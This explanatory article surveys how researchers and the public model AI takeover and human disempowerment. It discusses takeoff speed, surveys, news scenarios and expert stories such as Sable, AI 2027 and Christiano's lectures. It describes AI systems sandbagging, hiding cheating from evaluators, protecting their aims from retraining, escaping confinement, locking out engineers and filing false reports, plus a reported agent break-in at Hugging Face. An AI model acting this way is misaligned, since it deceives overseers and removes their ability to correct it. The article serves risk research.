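# How researchers model human disempowerment by AI: pace, surprise and predictability

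## What disempowerment, pace and surprise mean

Human disempowerment by artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible future in which people lastingly lose the ability to steer their own societies, whether or not they survive. Experts disagree about how seriously to take it. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) notes in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that, of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Yann LeCun has called an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton treat it as a real concern.

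Researchers differ on what counts as people losing control to AI, when to start and stop measuring the time it takes, and what people would have to notice to see it coming. The answers to how long a loss of control would take and whether anyone would foresee it depend on these choices.

### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

Most people who imagine humans disempowered by AI picture a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and humans can no longer stop them. Disempowerment is the wider term, because people can lose the ability to steer what happens without any AI system having seized it. Extinction means that no humans remain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction takes much more than a disaster, even a global one, because human populations live far apart, some depend much less than others on modern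 infrastructure, and survivors may adapt after institutions have collapsed.

Each of these can happen without some of the others. In Bales's example of disempowerment without takeover, people use AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for anyone to understand or shape. *Gradual disempowerment*, in which human influence shrinks step by step as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, also involves no seizure of power. If AI systems ran everything and kept humans alive in comfort, that would be takeover without extinction. Extinction could also happen without takeover if a small group used an AI tool to develop a weapon that killed everyone. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, would class that as misuse, where the system may work exactly as its makers designed it and the danger comes from human intent.

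Not every author keeps the terms apart. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, treats extinction as one example of permanent disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the word on a much smaller scale, applying it to a person who comes away from a single chatbot conversation with a distorted picture of reality or acts against their own values. A probability of "disempowerment" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which meaning its author intended.

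The definition includes "lastingly" because people often delegate decisions and later take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only when people have lost both meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and any realistic means of recovering it. A country that lets software set its interest rates has handed over a task, but it still controls its direction if its parliament can change the arrangement.

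Short of that endpoint, people can have more or less control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so it depends on which person or group is meant and what level of goal. On their definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts something they depend on, even if no AI system gains control of anything. Systems far less capable than the superhuman ones in most takeover stories could cause such a loss.

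### Does AI gaining power mean people losing it?

Most arguments about takeover try to show that AI systems might acquire a great deal of power. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that they do, and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. He guesses, however, that AI will not seek power insatiably.

He starts from two meanings of "power". *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and *power-to* is the ability to do a wide range of things. Disempowerment can take several forms. In *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. The power has to be illegitimate because a good basketball coach has power over a willing team without disempowering the players. In *incapacitation*, people lose the power to build a decent life, with food, shelter and company. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses influence over the direction of civilisation.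 Most writing on takeover is about this last form.

Bales finds that the word "power" is ambiguous in the argument that humans will probably lose power because AI systems will gain it. The argument assumes that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. This is true of domination, since every dominator needs someone to dominate. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, resources and technology help with almost any goal. That kind of power is power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and the patients can do more with their lives as well.

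Bales then builds two better arguments. In one, AI systems seek power over people as a means to something else, perhaps to use human labour or to stop humans from shutting them down or building a rival. This requires AI capabilities to fall in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where the systems are strong enough to overpower people but could still benefit from human labour or be threatened by human resistance. The argument is simplest if force serves the AI systems better than trade. Bales doubts that it always would, since people would fight back and might find allies among competing AI systems.

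His other argument does not depend on such a zone. AI systems that gather resources for their own purposes might leave too little for people or make the world harder to live in, even if they never gave anyone an order.

Both arguments depend on the scope of the systems' goals. An AI system that only has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute has little use for extra resources. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, can always use more. Bales treats it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will come to have such unbounded goals. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if extremely capable systems have them, and notably weaker otherwise.

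One of Bales's cases shows that whether humanity counts as disempowered can depend on the definition. Humans keep most of Earth's resources and maintain a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The AI systems might leave Earth alone out of some small concern for people, or because humans have weapons that make an attack not worthwhile. Bales counts humanity as largely disenfranchised here, since it has no say in most of what civilisation becomes. But these people still steer their own society, so they would not be disempowered under a definition based on that ability.

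### Three clocks

People who argue about how fast AI could take control are often timing different things. The capability clock measures how fast AI improves, the power clock how fast AI systems gain power in the world, and the awareness clock how fast people notice.

Most technical work concerns the capability clock. *Takeoff* is the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI far beyond them, and takeoff speed is measured by how long this takes. An *intelligence explosion* is a takeoff driven by AI that does AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Authors differ on where takeoff starts and ends. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) mostly measures the time from when AI could, without much adaptation, replace people in a fifth of all cognitive work to when it could replace them in all of it, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. This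 period ends at about the point where takeoff, as usually defined, begins.

Davidson also reports a measure based on economic output from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A forum post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argues that "slow" leads people to confuse how smoothly AI improves with how soon it arrives, and its author prefers "smooth" and "sharp". The textbook of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) similarly distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its continuity, meaning how closely progress follows trends that people could have extrapolated.

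AI's power can grow at quite a different pace from its capabilities. Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff", the time from AI having a significant effect on the world to AI transforming it as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Capabilities could grow fast and power slowly if AI went from useful to superhuman very quickly, but regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks kept it out of most of the economy and gave way only over many decades. Power could also shift suddenly after slow progress in capabilities. AI might improve little by little and have hardly any influence for years because regulators allow it almost no role in the economy, until a system that can do all human cognitive work, with goals its makers never intended, takes power by force.

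Economic impact is only a proxy for power, and Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that it is a poor one. He focuses on the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This would probably be a drawn-out period and could come years before any visible seizure of power. *Pace* is the time from the first recognisable step towards loss of control to the point where people can no longer reverse it, so the period it measures may end before any seizure of power is visible.

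In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents, so the point of no return passes while the takeoff is still slow by Christiano's measure.

On the awareness clock, Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. When people lose influence gradually, the loss may be too subtle for anyone to detect before they have ceded their authority, a problem that *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises for armed forces. A slow takeoff should make noticing easier because, as *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* describes, AI would be changing the economy and society well before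 it surpassed people. But noticing may not be enough. Kokotajlo also sketches a world in which weaker AI systems are hugely profitable, smaller failures have given plenty of warning and everyone is already alarmed, yet the point of no return still arrives before economic growth has sped up.

### Predicting the outcome, the route and the date

A forecast can be about the outcome (what people end up losing), the route (the chain of events that leads there) or the date. Dung's thesis that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 specifies an outcome and a latest date, but no particular route. Someone who writes a detailed scenario has to choose a route, often with dates, and may well think that exact sequence very unlikely.

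An outcome can be much easier to predict than the route to it. Kokotajlo lists eight kinds of scenario in which the point of no return comes before economic growth accelerates, adds a ninth for whatever he has missed, and notes that having several makes it more likely that at least one will happen. As a made-up example, if ten routes led to an outcome, each had a 3% probability, and at most one could occur, the outcome would have a 30% probability. Anyone who picked one route in advance would still have a 97% chance of being wrong.

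The reverse mistake is to treat good evidence for one part of a route to an outcome as evidence for the outcome itself. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separate evidence that a system can cause serious harm, that the harm would spread, that safeguards would fail, and that recovery would be impossible. They also ask for a stated period, because avoiding extinction for a fixed number of years is a different claim from avoiding it for good.

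### Surprise and warning

An *unforeseen strategy* is a way of reaching a goal that a system's designers or opponents had not considered. Many known examples come from *specification gaming*, in which an AI system scores well on the measured objective but, as Grey and Segerie describe it, violates the intention behind its instructions. The consequences range from a useless result to damage outside the laboratory, as in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

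A *strategic surprise* is a move that the other side is unprepared for, because someone hid it or because they misread it or thought it impossible. The move does not have to be original. A bank may know that its own staff can commit fraud and still lose money to a trusted clerk. Similarly, people could discuss a certain kind of AI takeover for decades and still be unprepared when it happened. An unforeseen strategy in a computer game, however, may surprise its programmers without threatening anyone.

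A *warning sign* is an observable event that indicates a loss of control is more likely, and that occurs while people can still prevent it. A surge in economic growth that came only after the point of no return would not be a warning sign, even though it would be excellent evidence of a loss of control.

### From stories to equations

Researchers use the word "model" for anything from a written story to a set of equations. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, borrowed from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, in which risk modelling combines two tasks. Scenario building sets out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation assigns those steps a likelihood and a severity, in words, on a scoring scale or as probabilities. They argue that people need the estimates to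 weigh costs against benefits, and that estimates made without scenarios miss parts of the risk. A test score for an AI system's abilities is only an input to such a model, because it doesn't show how likely or how severe a harm would be. They say most existing work on AI does the two tasks separately.

Nor does an equation always bring measurement with it. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can keep under control as

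G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where t is time. If capability grows faster than control, G rises. But neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula remains shorthand for an idea. Its authors add that a widening gap may still be safe if the safeguards have enough margin, and that a constant gap may already be dangerous.

The evidence on pace and surprise is just as varied. Films, news reports and opinion polls record how the public imagines an AI catastrophe. Experts write scenarios of a sudden takeover or a slow loss of influence, mostly to describe how it would happen. Theorists ask whether anyone can predict what a stronger problem-solver will do. Growth models describe how fast AI capabilities increase, but on their own they don't cover how fast humans lose power. In simulations, players or programs compete to show who ends up in control. Risk analysts split a catastrophe into steps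 and estimate the probability of each. Tests and real incidents show how existing AI systems behave, but applying those findings to far more capable systems takes further argument. Where there are no data, researchers use *expert elicitation*, a structured way of getting probabilities from specialists, most often for the outcome and the date.

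## How the public pictures an AI catastrophe

Writers imagined machines taking control long before anyone could build an AI system. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a nation bans machinery for fear of what it might become. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers revolt and kill most of humanity.

In another common plot, people fight a long war against robots, as in the *Terminator* films and the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns of a "good story bias" towards scenarios that make a good plot. A long war makes a better plot than a takeover that succeeds overnight because it gives the heroes time to fight back and a chance of winning.

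In a third kind of story, the machine does its job rather than rebelling, but in a way nobody wanted. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to protect people from harm stop them from doing almost anything. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), defence computers seize control of the world to carry out their instruction to prevent war.

In a few stories, people give up control without a struggle. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, mention two, E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) and the film *WALL-E*, when they warn that humanity could absent-mindedly hand its decisions to machines.

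### From film plots to news stories

Journalists borrow from these plots. Ara's *The day that AI became the new villain of the movie* (2026) recalls a familiar kind of film, in which a criminal sabotages a country's power, transport or banks until the heroes stop him at the last moment. The villain used to be a human computer genius, and AI is now taking that role.

Explanatory journalism covers more possibilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths, in which people either use AI as a weapon or lose control of it. On the second path, an AI system might escape oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown. Axios adds that today's systems would have to get much better at long-term planning and at hiding what they do. It reports warnings about the next decade, but doesn't estimate how long a loss of control would take once it began.

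Other writers imagine sudden accidents. In March 2026 The Spectator suggested that an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl disaster might be a stock market crash, in which trading systems trained on the same data all sell at once in response to one ambiguous headline. It also described hundreds of identical driverless cars misreading the road the morning after a software update. Such accidents could do great damage within minutes, but people would still be in charge afterwards.

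Press coverage of AI includes optimism as well as frightening stories. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of three decades of *New York Times* articles that found more optimism than pessimism about AI. It also cites a study of newspaper headlines that found their tone grew more negative after ChatGPT launched.

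### One night in a data centre

In late November 2026 the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, ran a front-page story by Guy Adams that imagined an AI apocalypse unfolding within hours. Adams consulted experts and asked several AI chatbots to describe, minute by minute, what would happen. Greek and Romanian websites retold the story at length in articles including Newsbomb's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, empisteutiko.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) and *Cum ar putea Apocalipsa AI să distrugă omenirea?*

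A second Greek version, Newsbomb's *Λεπτό προς λεπτό* ("Minute by minute"), gives the times. At 00:01 British time, faulty software makes servers fail in a data centre on the American east coast. The AI system that runs the centre has instructions to protect sensitive data and keep services running. Isolating the damaged networks would be the safest repair, but it would interrupt banking, government services and power supplies.

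At 00:03 the system starts writing a patch and leaves the networks running. Then, for the first time, it temporarily locks people out of the servers, because outside interference might slow the repair.

Technicians who try to restart the machines get an error message that their access would create a security risk. At 00:42 staff at a New York hospital can't log in, and a blood test is delayed, so nobody spots a young woman's sepsis. By 01:00 the faulty update has reached identical AI systems in dozens of countries, which have also locked out their engineers. Keeping people out uses up computing power, so the systems start to treat humanity as an enemy. Soon afterwards they begin recruiting other AI systems, and share prices swing wildly.

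Just after 02:00, Western intelligence chiefs conclude that a hostile state has launched a cyberattack. In the Romanian version, some AI systems then file false incident reports to mislead their operators. The American president wants to strike back before anyone has identified a culprit. No single switch can stop the system, and blackouts follow. According to the introduction, nuclear weapons will also be involved.

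How fast the catastrophe unfolds depends on when people lose the ability to reverse it. HeadTopics' *Experts Warn AI Apocalypse Risk Is Exceptionally High Within Three Years*, an English repost of the opening, places the point of no return at the lockout, two minutes after the first warning light. The Romanian version cites Bostrom for the idea that it may already be too late once AI systems start deceiving their operators, which happens at around 03:30. Either way, people have a few hours at most.

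Events can move this quickly only because people had already given the AI systems so much control. When the story opens, identical systems run cloud services for governments, banks and energy companies around the world, and can decide who may log in. Handing over that much control would presumably have taken years. If the handover counts as the first step towards losing control, the loss is far slower than the clock times suggest.

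Adams makes the opening more believable by recalling real failures. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services took Snapchat, Reddit and two British banks offline for 15 hours. That outage supports the idea that one fault can spread widely, but the imagined crisis lasts longer because AI systems keep engineers out in many countries at once. Officials in the story would have to hack into a series of highly secure networks to stop the systems, although in reality they could also try cutting the power to the buildings that house them.

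The story contains two kinds of surprise. The lockout is an unforeseen but fairly believable strategy, since a system whose only goal was to finish its repair might have reason to keep people away. The intelligence chiefs then suffer a strategic surprise when they misread what is happening, even though one of them, the head of MI5 (Britain's domestic security service), had recently warned about AI.

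The change at 01:00 is harder to believe. If fighting off engineers wastes computing power, the systems could save that power by letting the engineers in, and Adams gives little reason why they would choose war with humanity. Chatbots learn from existing writing, so a chatbot asked for an AI apocalypse will probably reuse plots that people have already written. The scenario is therefore better evidence of how people imagine a catastrophe than of how one would happen.

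Some retellings confuse how soon a takeover might come with how long it would take. Newsbomb begins with Paul Christiano's warning that AI systems might try to take over within three years. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself (Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Newsbomb calls three years the optimistic scenario and suggests that less than 24 hours may be more likely. Both figures could be right, because the three years are the time until an attempt and the 24 hours are how long the attempt would take.

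A column published a week later, Cyprus Mail's *The artificial intelligence crash* (2026), imagines an intelligence explosion in which a chain of ever cleverer AI systems leads to a superintelligence "in mere seconds", and people might not notice until it was too late. In the *Daily Mail* story, the AI systems gain power within hours without becoming any more intelligent, whereas here their intelligence increases rapidly. Companies now take weeks or months to train a new model, so building a chain of successors within seconds would require a completely different method.

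### What surveys ask

Surveys cover people other than columnists and screenwriters, but researchers seldom ask them how a catastrophe would happen. Brauner and colleagues came closer than most by giving 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts short descriptions of possible AI futures. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 futures for how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable they were.

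On the whole, the public thought the scenarios less likely than the experts did, but also riskier and less beneficial. The two groups largely agreed about criminal uses of AI. They differed more over AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions, the kinds of handover that could lead to gradual disempowerment.

One of the 71 scenarios, "AI considers humans as a threat", describes the attitude of the machines in many films but not what the AI would do. A person who rated it as likely might have imagined a robot war, a data-centre lockout or no specific event.

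Anthis and colleagues surveyed 3,500 American adults in three waves, one in 2021 and two in 2023. By 2023, one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning that they could have good or bad experiences. A ban on AI smarter than humans had 63% support, and a ban on sentient AI had 69%. Some of this support may come from concern that sentient AI could suffer, rather than from fear of AI. Opinion may also have changed during the three years of rapid progress in AI since then.

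*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a much smaller survey of how an audience responded to the case for extreme danger at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

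Before and after the event, audience members were asked to estimate the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. About 180 people were present, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

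Most people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The rise was largest among people who had heard little about the subject. Nine of those 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, which is too few to show a trend.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Even before the talk, their median estimate was far above the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The question also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so it's unclear which outcome someone who answered 70% had in mind.

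People can also agree that AI is dangerous without giving a probability. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96% at the event. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement, and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024.

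None of these results shows how fast people think a loss of control would happen. The Harvard question had no time limit, and Brauner and colleagues measured likelihood, risk, benefit and value. Anthis and colleagues asked when sentient AI would arrive, and the median answer was five years, but that forecast doesn't cover how quickly any takeover would follow or unfold.

### Do warnings of catastrophe change minds?

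The Harvard event had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so it can't show which part of the evening changed people's minds. Experiments can separate the effects of different messages. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits.

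Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is evidence against the common objection that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems AI is already causing. Extinction may still be a poor campaign message, since it had the least effect of the messages tested in a separate study with 1,063 respondents.

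### Why fast growth is easy to underestimate

People who follow the news about AI can still misjudge how fast it is advancing because of *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps multiplying by the same factor.

Suppose that an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. The system could complete two-hour tasks after four months, four-hour tasks after eight months, and 64-hour tasks after two years. Someone who saw the gain of two hours between the fourth and eighth months might expect the same gain every four months, and so predict only 12 hours at the two-year mark.

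Half of that would come in the last four months, since the figure after 20 months is only 32 hours. A person with this bias could watch the whole process and still find the end sudden. But the bias makes people expect too little only if growth continues exponentially, and the example concerns capability rather than power.

### Where the public and experts differ

Both the public and many experts think a capable AI system might do something its makers did not foresee. The lockout in the *Daily Mail* story would fit easily into an expert discussion of specification gaming, because the system pursues the goals it was given and people get in its way.

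Most experts who worry about an AI takeover don't expect the system to hate anyone. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared the danger to engineers flooding an anthill for a hydroelectric project, though they have nothing against ants. Bales's argument that AI systems might use up resources people need doesn't assume hostility either. In the *Daily Mail* story, by contrast, the systems decide that humanity is an enemy, and in many films the machines want revenge or freedom.

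Films also tend to make consciousness the turning point. Skynet, the AI in *Terminator*, attacks people once it becomes self-aware. But a system could lock engineers out of a data centre without feeling anything, so sentience matters more to how people should treat it than to whether it could take control.

The public also pictures a long war, whereas some researchers think a real takeover attempt would succeed or fail quickly, since a system able to plan well would have little reason to start a fight it might lose. Yoshua Bengio has complained that films like *Terminator* don't fit how people build AI systems today.

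Gradual disempowerment gets less attention in these stories, perhaps because it has no villain and no single moment of disaster. People who expect an attack by hostile robots might not recognise it as a warning sign if a court or government department slowly stopped making its own decisions.

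## Expert scenarios of a sudden takeover

Researchers who write takeover scenarios usually start with the AI systems of the day, or slightly better ones, and try to make each step follow from the last. At every step, they consider the information, goals and abilities of the people and the AI systems. If a step works only because someone behaves foolishly or a machine gains an ability without explanation, the author has to revise it.

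The strategist Herman Kahn made the method popular in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where he worked out how a nuclear war might begin and develop. He had no record of such wars to study, and researchers who worry about an AI takeover have the same problem. Writing a story forces them to be specific. In an essay, a writer can claim that an AI system would "gain resources" without mentioning who pays for its computers, but a writer who tells the story month by month has to explain where the money comes from.

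### Minutes, hours or days

Most of today's takeover scenarios derive from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days. A fast takeoff would leave no time to pass a law, and he thought people might notice nothing unusual until they had already lost.

He divided the takeover that could follow into four phases. At first, programmers do most of the work improving the AI. Then the AI becomes better at this work than they are, which sets off an intelligence explosion. Next it prepares in secret, hiding how capable it is while it looks for a way to escape its confinement. Finally, once it is so strong that it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly.

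Bostrom listed six abilities that could each bring an AI great power, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation. Skill at improving AI matters most at the start, because a system that has it can acquire the others. In this scenario, the AI's power therefore grows almost as fast as its capabilities, and people barely begin to notice what is happening.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) still expect something similar. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to AI that far surpasses people. One of their examples is the board game Go, where, within a year, AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times. AI can't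 practise running an army that way, so Go is weak evidence about how quickly it would learn to.

### A plan made in one night

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares tell a takeover story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company, Galvanic, has built an AI called Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in a form that people can't read, and performs better the more chips it runs on at once. One night Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to see whether it can solve some famous mathematical problems.

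While working on the mathematics, Sable realizes that it could get more of what it wants if people did not control it. It knows that Galvanic will train it further on whatever reasoning succeeds that night, so its first hidden step is to solve problems in a way that will make this training preserve its aims.

Galvanic later puts Sable to work for customers. A copy escapes to computers outside the company's control, raises money, and recruits people, many of whom don't know they are working for an AI. It also interferes with rival AI projects. It doesn't immediately build a more intelligent successor because, like its makers, it can't yet be sure that a successor would share its goals.

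Sable then releases an engineered disease that leaves survivors with cancer. People need AI to search for treatments and robots to replace the workers they lost, so they hand AI more and more computing power and industry. Sable eventually learns how to make itself far more intelligent without losing its goals. It expands its factories until the planet is uninhabitable, and humanity dies as a side effect.

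Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the outcome but not about the steps leading to it, and they chose this scenario to make the danger concrete. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write AI 2027, objected in a 2025 review that the plot depends on a sudden technical breakthrough. The objection is fair, because few of the later steps would work if Sable had gained its abilities over two years while Galvanic was watching. The disease and the escape also appear in other scenarios, but Sable's head start comes from its night on 200,000 chips.

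### A vote to race or slow down

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, has no such leap. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents and uses each to help develop the next. The five writers worked through the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next until they reached an ending, and then threw the draft away and started again.

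In the story, OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027. Agent-3 is better at programming than any person, and OpenBrain's research methods improve four times as fast as they would with people alone. Agent-3 sometimes flatters its users or hides evidence of its failures, but it has no plan to work against them. By September its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times the speed of human thought, so each does roughly a year's thinking every week.

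Agent-4's aims conflict with those of its makers. OpenBrain asks it to design the next system, Agent-5, and make sure that Agent-5 obeys the company's rules. Agent-4 secretly plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead.

Staff find some evidence of this. When they add random noise to Agent-4's internal processing, it gets better at safety research, as if it had been holding back. Simple tools for detecting deception in its internal activity also raise alarms, though none of this proves that Agent-4 is plotting. An employee leaks a memo to the press, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system, with China only a few months behind.

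The story splits at this point. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on with minor fixes. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is so useful and persuasive that officials come to rely on it for almost everything. Agent-5 makes a secret deal with China's leading AI, and the two governments, advised by their AI systems, agree to a treaty that gives those systems even more control. For the next two years, people enjoy extraordinary wealth while robots build factories. In 2030, the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

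In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut off the copies of Agent-4 from their shared memory and question them separately. The copies' lies no longer match, so OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older systems whose reasoning people can read. It still builds a superintelligence in 2028, but this one obeys the committee, which leaves a very small group of people with enormous power.

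The first ending reflects the method better than the second. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they weren't aiming for any particular ending when they wrote the first. They added the slowdown ending, which took several attempts, because they also wanted to describe a more hopeful outcome. An author who knows where the story has to end is more likely to choose convenient steps.

Kokotajlo has not become much more relaxed about the pace since then. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo debated the AI researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, but Patel was surprised by how much the two agreed.

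### From cheating on tests to running the company

Paul Christiano used the Hinton Lectures, which he gave over three evenings in Toronto in November 2026, to explain how a takeover might happen. He began with something that AI systems already do and asked how it could get worse, rather than inventing a company and characters.

Developers train AI systems by rewarding them for good results, and some systems learn that cheating is a quick way to get a high score. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano described agents that responded to penalties for cheating by hiding it better. Such a system has a reason to hide what it is doing from its evaluators even if it has no interest in ruling the world, and this concealment is the first hidden step in Christiano's account.

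The people checking the AI systems then become the main obstacle. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), Christiano said that AI systems in this position would prefer people to be distracted or to rely on information already tampered with. They might take control of the company that runs them, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies. Each gain would make the next one easier, until people could no longer stop them.

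In a talk abstract, *The loss of control of AI* (2026), Michael Cohen gives a more formal reason why reward could lead to conflict. Developers train reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, to get as much reward as possible over the long run. The surest way for an agent to do so is to control the source of the reward, which requires stopping people from interfering. Cohen thinks several training methods could prevent this, such as making the system imitate humans or optimize only for the immediate future, but they all seem to make it less capable, so a company that adopted them might fall behind its rivals.

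Christiano thinks the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that much of the sequence is already possible. OpenAI's agents cheated, hid it and ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. In the summary accompanying the transcript, Christiano and Wiblin say the main things missing were a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely. Christiano worries about the same kind of failure in the systems of 2028.

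The argument depends mostly on these missing steps. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, largely shares Christiano's concern, but he expects many people to doubt that such an incident could snowball. An AI system that had secured its high score might have no reason to control anything else, or might decide that going further was too risky. People might also notice in time. In Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano replies that a company might be unable to afford to undo the damage once very capable systems had spread through its computers.

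Christiano has held views like these for years. He gave a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* in 2023, and Mowshowitz thinks Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the dates. His account is therefore not a hurried reaction to one alarming summer, but having long expected such a scenario may also make him quick to see early signs of it.

### What people could have noticed

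The table compares the three accounts, using the race ending for *AI 2027*. None of them gives the exact moment when people lose the ability to recover, so the last row is partly interpretation.

| | Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | *AI 2027*, race ending | Christiano's lectures (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting capability | One new system that becomes far more capable when it runs on many chips | Agents that speed up AI research, then surpass all human researchers | Agents like those of 2026, followed by systems that outperform the best humans |
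| First hidden step | The system protects its aims from further training | Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself | Systems conceal their cheating from evaluators |
| What people could have noticed | They can't read the system's reasoning | Suspicious test results, and a leaked memo | Cheating and concealment in tests and real incidents |
| Time to the point of no return | Not dated; probably soon after the escape | A few months after Agent-4 appears | Not dated; AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman in a few months |

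The people in *AI 2027* have the best chance of saving themselves because they know about the danger and vote on it. They lose because the evidence is ambiguous and a rival is close behind. Galvanic's staff never get evidence that good. In both stories, the visible disaster comes long after the point of no return. The delay in *AI 2027* is more than two years, and people living through that ending would remember 2029 as prosperous.

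Christiano expects a mixture of the two, with plenty of warning signs and institutions that are slow to act on them. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he doubts that companies' risk assessments and governance are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Tests may also become less informative. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in his third lecture that AI systems can detect tests and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to want.

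People outside the AI companies see even less. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that three researchers from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data on the speed of progress. Christiano said they reached a conclusion similar to his, but they couldn't publish the data. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, roughly two months before the company told the public. A two-month delay would have used up much of the time available in *AI 2027*.

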